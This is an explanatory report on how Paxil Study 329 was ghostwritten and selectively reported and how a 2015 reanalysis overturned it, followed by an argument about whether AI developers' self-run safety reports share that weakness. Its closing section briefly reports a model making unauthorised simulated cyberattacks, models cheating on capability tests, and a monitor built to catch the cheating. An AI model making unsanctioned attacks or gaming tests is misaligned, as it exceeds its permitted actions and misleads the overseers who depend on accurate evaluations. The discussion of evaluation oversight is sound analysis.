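# Paxil Study 329, its reanalysis, and what they imply for AI developers' own safety evaluations

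## The trial and the 2001 article

Study 329 was a clinical trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil in North America and Seroxat in Britain, in adolescents with major depression. The trial ran from 1994 to 1998 with funding from the drug company SmithKline Beecham, which became GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in a merger in 2000. A 2001 article in a psychiatric journal presented paroxetine as effective and well tolerated in this age group. In 2015 independent researchers reanalysed the company's data and found that paroxetine worked no better than a placebo and did more harm.

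Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models also test the safety of their own products and report the results. By analogy with Study 329, one can argue that these reports can mislead and that outsiders should be able to examine the records behind them. The strength of the analogy depends on how the first report of the trial came to differ from the data.

### How the trial worked

Many depressed people improve with time, or because a clinician is paying attention to them. To isolate the effect of a drug, a trial gives some patients a placebo, an inert pill that looks like the drug, and measures how much they improve without it. A randomised trial assigns patients to the drug or the placebo by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the clinicians who rate them know who is taking what, so their hopes don't influence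 the ratings.

Study 329 compared paroxetine with a placebo and with imipramine, an older antidepressant. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), the reanalysis, describes the design. Twelve academic psychiatry centres, ten in the United States and two in Canada, enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 who had been depressed for at least eight weeks. For eight weeks, 93 took paroxetine, 95 imipramine and 87 a placebo. SmithKline Beecham hid all the tablets inside bluish-green capsules and kept the computer-generated list that matched patient numbers to treatments. Every patient also received a weekly 45-minute session of supportive psychotherapy. The centres excluded adolescents who had a definite suicide plan, had attempted suicide in the current episode or had ever attempted it by overdose, so the patients began the trial at lower risk of suicide than many depressed teenagers.

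Clinicians scored patients' depression symptoms on the Hamilton scale, which ran from 0 to 52, with higher scores meaning worse depression. Patients needed a score of at least 12 to enter. The trial had two primary outcomes, the measures named in advance as the main test of whether the treatment works. One was the average change in Hamilton score over the eight weeks. The other was the proportion of "responders", patients whose score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. Six secondary outcomes covered other ratings of mood and functioning, predictors of response, and relapse in a six-month continuation phase.

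The planners also fixed how large a benefit would matter to a patient: a difference of 4 points on the Hamilton scale between drug and placebo. They expected scores to vary with a standard deviation of 10, which made the effect they were looking for 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size they needed 100 patients in each group. Recruitment went slowly. A check on the first 189 patients, made without revealing who was taking what, showed a standard deviation of only 8. The same 4 points would stand out more clearly against a smaller spread, and the company cut its target from 300 patients to 275. (The reanalysis put the actual difference between paroxetine and placebo at 1.6 points.)

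A trial like this produces four kinds of document. The protocol, written beforehand, fixes what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. Case report forms are the original records on each participant, and for Study 329 they came to about 77,000 pages. The company uses them to compile a clinical study report, its full internal account of the trial, with tables and listings by patient. The journal article comes last. It is a few pages long and is the only one of the four that most doctors will ever see.

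SmithKline Beecham controlled the trial's protocol, clinical study report and records. Academic psychiatrists led by Martin Keller of Brown University had proposed the trial and shaped much of its design, but the protocol was a company document. The title page of the clinical study report, GSK's *A Multi-center, Double-blind, Placebo Controlled Study of Paroxetine and Imipramine in Adolescents* (1998), lists only authors from the company's clinical research and biometrics departments. McHenry and Jureidini (2008), in *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting*, found that the company's contract with its investigators made the data company property and forbade any publication without company approval.

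McHenry, a philosopher, and Jureidini, a psychiatrist who later joined the reanalysis, are also the main scholarly source on how the article came about. They drew on some 10,000 pages of internal documents and on sworn testimony from a lawsuit over Paxil. They disclose that the plaintiffs' law firm, Baum Hedlund, had paid them both to analyse the documents. This is a reason to treat their interpretations with care, but less of a reason to doubt the documents, most of which they quote and cite by date.

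### The company's plan for the results

By October 1998 SmithKline Beecham knew that Study 329 had failed on its primary outcomes. That month its Central Medical Affairs Team wrote a position document on how to handle this trial and Study 377, a second trial in adolescents that had also failed. McHenry and Jureidini quote the team's target, which was to manage the release of the data so as "to minimize any potential negative commercial impact". The team planned to present "positive data from Study 329" at a European conference in Paris that November and to move ahead with a full manuscript, but it had no such plan for Study 377. It also judged that stating on the drug's label that efficacy had not been demonstrated would be "commercially unacceptable", because this would damage paroxetine's standing more generally.

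The document became public in 2004, after a leak during litigation. A GSK spokesperson replied that it drew an inappropriate conclusion and did not fit the facts, and that the company had given regulators all the safety data they required and had told physicians about the results through posters, abstracts and other publications. This reply does not change the plan's stated purpose. The document describes the trial as a failure on its main measures and gives a commercial reason for publishing only selected parts of it.

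### Who wrote the article

The company had already found a writer in Scientific Therapeutics Information, a New Jersey medical communications agency that offered in 1998 to produce the manuscript for $17,250. McHenry and Jureidini report that, under the contract, only the company would review the first draft, the lead author would join for the second, and the full list of authors would see the fourth "for comment". In practice, some of the academics began revising after the first draft, and the text went through about eleven drafts.

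Sally Laden, an associate editorial director at the agency, prepared the drafts. The title page of the first draft, dated December 1998, listed the manuscript as prepared by Laden for James McCafferty of SmithKline Beecham. The copies sent to journals did not include that page. The published article listed 22 authors, including McCafferty and a company statistician, and acknowledged Laden in small print for "editorial assistance".

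The people involved gave different accounts under oath of who wrote the first draft. Neal Ryan, the second author, testified that Keller had prepared it. Keller testified that his ideas had generated it and that Laden had typed the words after discussion. Laden testified that she had written it alone and had not spoken to Keller until it was finished. McCafferty and the third author, Michael Strober, agreed that she had written it. In February 1999, Keller sent Laden a letter praising her "superb job" and enclosing "rather minor changes" from himself and two colleagues. McHenry and Jureidini concluded from the drafts and their margin notes that at least ten of the named clinicians had made no recognisable contribution to the content.

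Nine of the article's authors, including Keller, rejected the charge in a September 2015 letter to news outlets, which Healy (2015) reproduced with a reply in *Study 329*. They wrote that nothing about the drafting, revision or completion of the paper was ghostwriting. They said that academic investigators had started the study and that academics had written most of the report in collaboration with the company. Healy, a psychiatrist and co-author of the reanalysis, answered that a name in the acknowledgements is a fig leaf and that the real problem is listed authors who never had access to the data.

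The dispute is partly about what "ghostwriting" means. It usually means that a writer who is not named as an author drafts the article, and the 2001 article fits that definition according to the testimony of Laden, McCafferty and Strober. McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, treats it as a common variety of ghostwriting, in which academics take part in the trial and revise the text, while the sponsor hires the writer and supplies a summary of the results. The authors' denial would be right if the word meant that the academics did nothing, because Keller's group conceived the trial and several of them edited the manuscript. With acknowledged editorial help, by contrast, the authors write or at least direct the writing, and readers are told what the helper did and who paid. The 2001 article disclosed that SmithKline Beecham had funded the study, but not that the company had hired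 an agency to write it up.

Ghostwriting is also separate from selective reporting, which means publishing the results that favour a conclusion and leaving out or playing down the others. A hired writer can turn a clinical study report into an accurate article, and a company can report selectively without a hired writer by not publishing a failed trial, such as Study 377. The first draft of the Study 329 article involved both. Laden worked from a company synopsis because the full report ran to more than 1,400 pages. The report clearly gave two primary outcomes, but her draft gave eight, and paroxetine beat placebo on four of them. When asked under oath why, she said she did not know. After the company's statistician, Rosemary Oakes, objected that this misled the reader, the label changed from "primary" to "depression related", but the eight measures stayed. The true primary outcomes returned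 only during peer review.

The article's account of harms also changed between drafts. In this trial, an adverse event was serious if it put the patient in hospital, if it involved a suicidal gesture, or if the doctor considered it serious for some other reason. Eleven patients on paroxetine and two on placebo had such events. The first draft played them down so heavily that McCafferty complained and wrote his own paragraph, which described worsening depression, emotional lability, headache and hostility as related or possibly related to treatment. Shortly before publication, somebody changed it to say that the treating investigators had linked only one of the eleven cases, a headache, to paroxetine. McHenry and Jureidini believe this change came from inside the company, but they could not establish who made it or who was responsible for the eight outcomes. They consider this one of the dangers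 of ghostwriting, because when no named author answers for the whole text, nobody has to take responsibility for a distortion in it.

### What it claimed and how the company used it

*Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression*, by Keller, Ryan and colleagues, appeared in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* in July 2001. The researchers concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". The journal's editors have declined to retract the article because it included the negative results on the primary outcomes in a table.

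The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has never approved paroxetine for anyone under 18. American doctors may prescribe a drug for unapproved, or "off-label", uses, but its maker may not promote it for them. In April 2001, a GSK marketing employee pointed out that the company therefore could not use the article in promotion, though staff could send reprints to doctors who asked about children. In August another employee, Zachary Hawkins, sent the article to every Paxil sales representative with a memo announcing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescents. GSK also attached reprints to letters answering doctors who had asked about the drug after a sales visit. The letters began with a notice that the FDA had not approved the drug for this age group.

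Others working on Paxil did not see the trial as the success the article reported. In a 2001 email, an employee of Cohn & Wolfe, the company's public relations firm, explained that the firm had dropped its plans for wide media coverage after seeing the results, because the study "did not really show Paxil was effective". In April 2002, within a year of the article's publication, GSK sent the FDA data from three trials in depressed children and adolescents. Mosholder (2002) assessed the data for the agency in *Clinical Review*. According to Healy, the company described Study 329 in that submission as a negative trial, and the FDA agreed.

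Doctors had the 2001 journal article to go on. McHenry and Jureidini traced 153 later articles that commented on Study 329's efficacy results. By their count, 68 (44%) repeated the false claim that the drug had worked, another 54 would have left most readers with too favourable an impression, and 31 reported the results correctly. Deciding what counts as too favourable takes judgement, and McHenry and Jureidini were not neutral. The figure of 68 is firmer, because those articles called the trial positive or reported significance on a primary outcome that had not shown it.

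### The 2012 settlement

New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 over its unpublished paediatric trials. In a larger federal case, the company agreed in July 2012 to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $3 billion, then the largest health care fraud settlement in American history, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2012). Most of the $3 billion concerned other drugs and other conduct, although accounts of Study 329 often present it as the penalty for the article. The department's announcement of the sentence, *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012), gives the criminal fines for each drug.

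| Part of the settlement | Amount | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Paxil: misbranding, for use under 18 | $159.8 million | Guilty plea |
| Wellbutrin (antidepressant): misbranding | $554.4 million | Guilty plea |
| Avandia (diabetes drug): safety data missing from reports to the FDA | $242.6 million | Guilty plea |
| Forfeiture linked to Paxil and Wellbutrin | $43.2 million | Guilty plea |
| Off-label promotion and kickbacks, nine drugs including Paxil | $1,043 million | Civil allegations |
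| Avandia: misleading safety claims | $657 million | Civil allegations |
| Drug price reporting | $300 million | Civil allegations |

The criminal fine for Paxil was about 5% of the total. Some of the $1,043 million also relates to Paxil, but that sum covers nine drugs together.

GSK pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, misbranding Paxil, whose labelling was false and misleading about use in patients under 18. Prosecutors also alleged that the company had helped to prepare, publish and distribute a misleading journal article on Study 329, had not made available the data from two other failed trials, and had promoted the drug to doctors at dinners and spa events. The Justice Department said that, apart from the guilty pleas, the claims it was settling were "allegations only".

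The passages about the article are in the criminal charging document to which GSK pleaded guilty, but the company's lawyer, Thomas Lee, denied that GSK had ever admitted the article was false, misleading or part of a fraud. In a letter to the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, reproduced in *no fault retraction* (1boringoldman, 2012), he wrote that GSK had told the court it did not accept every factual allegation in the document, and that the academic authors had kept control of the article's contents throughout. In a note beneath the letter, the newspaper's editors quoted the plea agreement, in which the company "expressly and unequivocally admits that it committed the crimes charged", and pointed out that the charging document repeatedly calls the article false and misleading.

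Both statements can be true, because a company can admit a crime without accepting every fact prosecutors allege. The crime GSK admitted was misbranding a drug. Because it pleaded guilty, the case never went to trial, and no court had to decide whether the article had misreported Study 329.

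## What the 2015 reanalysis found

Seven researchers tested the 2001 article against the trial's data as part of Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT), a 2013 initiative in which outsiders publish or correct trials whose sponsors have not. RIAT's organisers asked GSK in June 2013 whether it planned to correct any of its trials, including Study 329. GSK did not indicate that it did, and later wrote that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". The team then obtained the company's records and reanalysed the trial, following the protocol wherever the article had departed from it.

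Le Noury and colleagues published the reanalysis in the *BMJ* in September 2015. They reached the opposite conclusion about efficacy from the same numbers, and their figures for harms differed from those in the original paper.

### Outcome switching

The two primary outcomes came out as follows.

| Result at eight weeks | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 points | 9.0 points | 9.1 points | 0.20 |
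| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 0.27 |

A P value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the treatments all worked equally well. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05, and neither outcome came close. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo on the Hamilton scale was 1.6 points, well short of the required 4. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated here from the published standard errors, runs from −0.7 to 3.9 points. The results are therefore compatible with a small benefit or none, but hardly with the 4-point benefit the trial was designed to detect.

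The reanalysis found no significant difference between paroxetine and placebo under any of three ways of handling missing scores, which mattered because more than a quarter of the paroxetine patients left before the eight weeks were up. The protocol's method carried each patient's last score forward. Among only the patients still in the trial at week eight, scores fell by 12.2 points on paroxetine and 10.5 on placebo (P=0.26). With a newer method that estimates the missing scores, the falls were 12.5 and 10.7 (P=0.24). The protocol's secondary outcomes showed no significant difference either.

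None of this contradicted the company's own calculations. Le Noury and colleagues found no discrepancies between their efficacy figures and those in the clinical study report. The article could call paroxetine effective because of outcome switching, a form of selective reporting in which measures that the protocol did not fix replace or overshadow those that it did. Four such measures appeared in the clinical study report and the article, and they were the only ones reported as significant. GSK still relies on them. Healy (2026), in *You Say Retractable, We Say Intractable*, quotes a summary on the company's French website that lists all four:

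- the single Hamilton item on depressed mood (P=0.003)
- the depression item from a diagnostic interview, the K-SADS-L (P=0.049)
- the share of patients whom clinicians rated "much" or "very much" improved (P=0.020)
- the share of patients in remission (P=0.019)

These measures closely resemble those specified in the protocol. For example, the protocol included the total Hamilton score, and the first measure on the list is one item from that scale. A trial that collects this much data offers many such variants, and the more of them analysts test, the more likely one is to favour the drug by chance. At the 0.05 threshold, a test of a useless drug gives a false positive one time in 20. Eight independent tests give at least one false positive 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸), and 28 tests do so 76% of the time. The article listed eight outcomes and the clinical study report listed 28, and for each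 outcome there were two drugs to compare with placebo.

Outcomes measured on the same patients are not independent, so these percentages are too high for Study 329. But the overlap also makes four positive results weaker evidence than they appear, because a group that improves more by chance will tend to score well on several related measures. Keller and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of outcomes. This gives a threshold of 0.006 for eight outcomes, which only the depressed mood item meets, and 0.0018 for 28, which none of them meets.

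As another safeguard against lucky results, the protocol required analysts to first run an overall test of whether the three groups differed by more than chance would explain. They could compare the groups in pairs only if that test was significant. The P values of 0.20 and 0.27 come from the overall test, so under the protocol the analysis should have stopped there. The clinical study report and the article left out the overall test and gave only the comparisons of each drug with placebo.

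Statisticians disagree about this rule. When the comparison of interest is paroxetine against placebo, including a third group on an ineffective drug can weaken the overall test and hide a real effect. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged the disagreement and printed the pairwise results in an appendix. The disagreement affects only how much weight to give the four added measures, because GSK conceded in its own summary that paroxetine's benefit on the primary outcomes "did not achieve statistical significance".

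The original authors defended those measures in their September 2015 letter, which Healy reproduced. They wrote that the academics, not the company, had added them before anyone broke the blind, because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited younger patients. They argued that the disagreement about efficacy was due entirely to an "arbitrary dismissal" of these outcomes. If the academics chose the measures before knowing which patients had received which treatment, they could not have picked them for favouring paroxetine.

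The evidence for that timing is thin. According to the clinical study report, the measures were in an analysis plan written about two months before the unblinding, but the report does not include the plan, and GSK did not produce it despite repeated requests. The protocol required the company to file any change as an amendment, and GSK filed amendments on other matters but none on these measures. In a reply published in the *BMJ* in early 2016, which Healy also reproduced, the reanalysts added that two of the four measures came from the Hamilton scale, which the original authors said they had come to doubt. They also reported that the four measures reached significance only at the eighth weekly assessment, a pattern they had not seen with any other antidepressant.

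Even if the authors' dates are right, the article's conclusion does not follow. Researchers may explore extra measures, and a promising result on one is a reason to run another trial. But it is not evidence that the drug is "effective" when the trial failed on both of its primary outcomes.

### How the harms shrank

For harms, the article, the company's report and the reanalysis give three different sets of figures.

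| | 2001 article | Clinical study report | 2015 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events, paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| Adverse events, placebo | 207 | 277 | 330 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, paroxetine | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, placebo | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The totals are the less informative half of the table, since the count rose on placebo too. Per patient, the article's figures put adverse events on paroxetine at 1.2 times the placebo level and the reanalysis puts them at 1.4 times. The larger difference is in the kind of event. Le Noury and colleagues counted 103 psychiatric events on paroxetine and 24 on placebo, and clinicians had rated 32 psychiatric events on paroxetine as severe, against 6 on placebo. Neither the article nor the clinical study report had a psychiatric category in which a reader could have seen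 this. (Imipramine's problem was the heart: 130 cardiovascular events, against 32 on placebo.)

Study 329 lost information at every step in reporting adverse events. A clinician wrote down each event, someone copied it into the company's listings, a coder gave it a standard name, and an author decided which names to group and print in the journal.

Copying adverse events from the case report forms into the company's listings lost less information than the other reporting steps. Le Noury and colleagues checked the forms of 93 patients, chosen because they had dropped out or become suicidal. They found 159 adverse events on the forms of patients taking paroxetine, and the company's listings included 136 of them. Twelve of the 23 missing events were psychiatric.

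SmithKline Beecham's coding also obscured harms. The company used its own dictionary, ADECS, which classed most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability" and aggression as "hostility". "Emotional lability" ordinarily means that someone's moods change quickly, so a doctor who read it in a table would not think of an overdose. The reanalysts recoded the clinicians' original words with MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators and GSK now use, which has separate terms for suicidal ideation and self-harm.

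The article then listed only the events that affected at least 5% of patients in a group. A coder could file agitation under agitation, anxiety, nervousness, hyperkinesis or emotional lability, so a problem that affected more than 10% of patients could be missing from the table because no single label reached 5%.

The article hid the psychiatric events that remained by grouping them under "nervous system" with headache and dizziness, which are common whatever a patient is taking. It listed 115 events under that heading on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, less than twice as many. Without headache and dizziness, which accounted for 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events, the counts are 61 and 15, or about four times as many on paroxetine. The clinical study report had filed headaches under "body as whole". Healy asked the original authors why the article had moved them, a question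 their letter had not addressed.

Finally, the original article discounted the serious events on paroxetine by relying on clinicians' opinions about whether the drug had caused them. Le Noury and colleagues gave these opinions no weight because some clinicians had learned what the patient was taking before they judged. One clinician, who knew that a suicidal patient was on placebo, called the event "definitely related" to the study medication on the grounds that it had failed to work.

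### Objections to the recount

The original authors objected that MedDRA did not exist for them to use, and that finding more events with a better tool fifteen years later is no criticism of their work. This is fair for many of the 481 events, but it does not explain the suicidal ones. The company's listings already contained the clinicians' own descriptions, which anyone could have read without a coding dictionary. A change of dictionary also cannot account for the drop from seven suicidal patients in the clinical study report to five in the article, since both used ADECS.

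Part of the rise from seven to eleven comes from the reanalysts' decision to count events during the taper, the one or two weeks in which patients came off the drug. The company's figure covers only the eight weeks of treatment. There is good reason to include the taper because stopping paroxetine can itself cause psychiatric symptoms; 19 patients had adverse events while tapering off paroxetine, and 15 of those events were psychiatric. Le Noury and colleagues said that other coders might reasonably classify some cases differently, three in particular, and they marked one of the two placebo cases as only "possible".

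Because the reanalysis relied on judgement calls like these, it matters who made them. Healy, like Jureidini, had worked for the plaintiffs' side in lawsuits over paroxetine, in his case as an expert witness. In a formal response in the *BMJ*, Keller and nine co-authors alleged that the reanalysis was biased and that its raters had not been blind. The second charge is wrong about the coding. According to Le Noury and colleagues, an assistant copied out the clinicians' descriptions without the drug names, and the team added the names only after finishing the coding. They also posted their data as *Data from: Restoring Study 329* (2016), so a sceptic can recode every case. Bias could still enter despite the blinding, since the team decided which period to count and which records to open. This is less of a concern for the efficacy results because they match the company's own.

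The original authors also accused the reanalysts of a double standard for applying a strict significance test to the drug's benefits and none to its harms. Le Noury and colleagues had already written that they knew of "no valid way of interpreting" such tests for harms. In a trial sized to detect a benefit, a real but uncommon harm will often fall short of significance, and a company could then dismiss it as chance.

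This report's own calculation of how easily chance could produce these differences uses a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers. P is about 0.21 for the article's 5 patients against 1, about 0.07 for the company's 7 against 1, and about 0.02 for the reanalysis's 11 against 2. A reader could reasonably have attributed the difference in the article's figures to chance, but that is much harder to do with the reanalysis's figures. The result still depends on a few patients. If all three of the most disputable cases were on paroxetine and another coder excluded them, the count would be 8 against 2 and P about 0.10. The test was also run after the results were known, on categories nobody had fixed in advance, so it calls for some of the same caution as the four added efficacy measures.

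The original authors also cited a pooled analysis by Bridge and colleagues, which had found no significant difference in suicidality between paroxetine and placebo. The reanalysts replied that Bridge and colleagues had taken their Study 329 figures from the 2001 article. If so, the pooled analysis is not independent support for the article, because it includes the same undercount.

The authors wrote in their letter that no consensus exists that would let anyone "definitively say they got it right" in a reanalysis. Healy agreed and called this the main reason for making the data available.

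The reanalysis has changed how some researchers use Study 329. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, a network meta-analysis, which pools trials of different drugs through the placebo they share, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) rated the trial at high risk of bias, citing the RIAT findings and selective reporting. Their main network of four trials took only raw end-of-trial scores for each group and did not include Study 329. They included it in a supplementary analysis of statistically adjusted differences, where paroxetine showed no clear advantage over placebo. Their rating does not independently confirm the reanalysis, because it relies on it, and they describe their own work as exploratory because they set its rules after the fact.

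### The journal's response

The main criticism of Study 329 was published long before 2015. In 2003 the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, which had published the original article, printed a letter from Jureidini and a colleague, Tonkin. They pointed out that paroxetine had not beaten placebo on either primary outcome, which could be seen from the article's own table. In *the lesson of Study 329*, 1boringoldman quotes their complaint of "distorted and unbalanced reporting" that had escaped the journal's editors.

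The journal, the authors and their universities rejected or ignored later requests for a retraction. The Brown Daily Herald (2013) reported that Healthy Skepticism, a campaign group, had asked Brown University in 2011 to support a retraction and that the dean of medicine had refused. The group wrote again after GSK's 2012 settlement and got no answer from the university's president. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that Brown had thoroughly reviewed Keller's part in the study more than a decade earlier.

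The journal took no action after the reanalysis either. Nine days after it appeared, the editor-in-chief, Andrés Martin, wrote to members of the academy that owns the journal. *aacap and jaacap respond…* (1boringoldman, 2015) reproduces his email, in which he said that his team had reviewed the allegations "several times over" and "found no basis for editorial action". He presented the two papers as part of normal scientific debate, with room for "varying interpretations". That description fits disagreements over how to code a borderline adverse event, but it fits the primary outcomes poorly because both sides report the same figures for them.

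The journal first attached an official warning to the article on 30 September 2025, 24 years after publication. The warning was an expression of concern, a notice that an article is in doubt and under review. In August, George Murgatroyd, a retired lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil, had sued the academy and the publisher Elsevier under a District of Columbia consumer protection law, arguing that they were selling a fraudulent article. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* quotes Murgatroyd and Jureidini as crediting the lawsuit for the notice. The timing supports them, but the journal would not say why it had acted. Peter Doshi, the *BMJ* editor who founded RIAT, called the notice "devoid of detail" because it did not specify the concerns.

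Judge Robert Okun dismissed the case on 24 March 2026 because Murgatroyd lacked standing, meaning the law did not entitle him to sue. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) gives two reasons. The law lets people sue on the public's behalf over goods they bought to test, but Murgatroyd had sworn that he bought the article for personal use, including research for a book. The judge also found it "a very large linguistic stretch" to treat a journal article as a consumer good, when the product a consumer would use is Paxil. He did not rule on whether the article was false. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'*, the dismissal was without prejudice, so Murgatroyd can file again.

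Healy said in July 2026 that the court had also thrown out the academy's claim for more than $100,000 in legal fees against Murgatroyd, who was preparing a second lawsuit. The journal had announced no outcome of its review by early December 2026, and the article remains in print with the expression of concern attached.

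## Whether AI developers' safety reports have the same weakness

Before releasing a model, an AI company usually tests it for dangerous abilities and for misbehaviour such as deception. It publishes the results in a document called a system card, which can run to hundreds of pages. The case for distrusting these developer-run evaluations by analogy with Study 329 has four premises:

1. The developer designs, runs and reports the test.
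2. The developer gains from a favourable result.
3. The developer can choose measures, categories and thresholds after seeing the results.
4. Readers cannot detect those choices from the report alone.

If all four premises are true, a system card could mislead in the way the 2001 article did, and outsiders would need the underlying records to find out. The premises describe a motive and an opportunity to mislead, but they do not show that any developer has done so.

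Others have compared AI with medicine, though for different purposes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked in *Safe before sale* (2023) what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* likens corporate AI safety research to the tobacco industry's interference in medical research, but concedes that some leading figures in AI draw attention to the technology's risks. Nobody appears to have named Study 329 as a precedent for AI evaluations.

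### Whether Study 329 was typical

The best evidence that Study 329's bad reporting was not an exception comes from the FDA's files. Companies seeking approval for a drug must send the agency their trial results, including results they never publish, so researchers can compare the agency's verdict on each trial with what appeared in the journals.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's judgments with the published results for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in adults. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as negative. A doctor who read every published article would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials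 (94%), while the FDA had counted 38 of 74 (51%).

Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials negative, and journals reported 7 of those as negative. The drugs still looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, but the gap had halved from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations.

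A 2026 dispute over ASCEND, a trial of the antidepressant Auvelity, suggests that the problem persists. Auvelity combines dextromethorphan with bupropion. According to Psychiatric Times' *positive results for dextromethorphan bupropion ascend phase 2 clinical trial*, the published article reported that depression scores fell by 13.7 points on the combination and 8.8 on bupropion alone (P<0.001). Kennedy, a physician who describes spending more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings, reports in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that the agency had judged the trial negative. Kennedy has also published a letter about it in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, which published the original article. This is one critic's reading of the files, and the FDA did approve the drug.

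The FDA has separately objected to how Axsome advertised its drug Auvelity. A print advertisement suggested that the drug relieved anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, and stated lower down that the analysis was unplanned and the results could have occurred by chance. The FDA told Axsome that this statement did not correct the misleading claim. The journal that published Study 329 was more lenient about a similar disclosure in that paper.

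These findings make selective reporting a known hazard of company-run drug trials. AI developers' safety reports may have the same weakness, depending on how the developers test and what they publish.

### Who runs the tests and who gains

Developers run most of the safety tests on their models, but outsiders run some. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published an unfavourable result. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI used a language model to simulate an entire hacking exercise, so that nothing the tested model did could reach a real target. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

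Other outside tests depend more on the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. METR was not paid, but it relied on Anthropic for access to the model and some information. METR (2026) discloses that it drafted its summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final version.

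The ghostwriting in Study 329 is a poor comparison for system cards, because a system card appears under the company's own name and nobody mistakes it for the work of independent academics. In METR's case, the outsider wrote the first draft and the company edited it, which reverses the order in Study 329. Both facts are public, though a reader can still ask how much the editing changed.

A commercial motive is plausible but less well documented than in Study 329. SmithKline Beecham's position document gave a commercial reason for how it handled the results, and no comparable document from an AI company is public. A favourable result lets a company release a product on schedule, but some people argue that alarming results help companies too. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes their suspicion that tests showing "rogue" behaviour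 could advertise a model's power or encourage regulation that hurts open-source competitors. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, rejects this and does not believe the companies set their models up to fail, though he thinks OpenAI tried and failed to present its own incident as a public relations success.

If the critics are right, a developer's interests could bias its reports towards overstating risk as well as understating it. There would still be reason to check the reports, but readers could not assume that the true risk is higher than the reported one.

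### How much a developer can choose afterwards

Critics needed the trial's protocol to show that Study 329's article had switched outcomes. AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe in general terms which abilities would require which precautions. But before a test begins, they do not usually publish a plan that fixes the number of runs, the scoring rule and the analysis. Without such a plan, a reader cannot tell whether a developer chose a measure before or after seeing the results.

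The clearest evidence that AI companies have chosen which results to report concerns capability rankings, not safety. Chatbot Arena is a website that scores models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

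Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, as testing many outcomes does, because each score is partly luck. If ten versions are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also placed their own versions on the real site and found that a company could rise in the rankings even if its versions were identical or nearly identical. The site's policy allowed this, but people reading the rankings did not know about it.

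AI developers train many versions of a model and can run safety tests on each one. METR, for example, stated that its observations of Mythos 5.2 came from an early version and dated from 23 September, almost seven weeks before it published them. A developer that tested several versions and reported only the safest would be repeating the leaderboard practice, but no published evidence shows a developer doing so.

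In May 2025, about a week before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets the precautions it must take as its models become more capable. The new version no longer required security strong enough to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing Opus 4. This resembles a changed threshold, but it concerned security precautions rather than a test score. Anthropic also listed the change publicly, whereas SmithKline Beecham filed no amendment for the four measures it added.

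Changing a measure after seeing data can also be good practice. AISI built an automated monitor to detect models that cheat in capability tests, then revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, and warned that the monitor's counts were lower bounds. AISI disclosed all of this, so readers can take it into account.

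### Labels and averages

In Study 329, the label "emotional lability" concealed suicidal behaviour. An AI developer could likewise describe an attack on a real person as a misunderstanding. Anthropic had the opportunity to do this after an incident in 2026, which two organisations then analysed separately.

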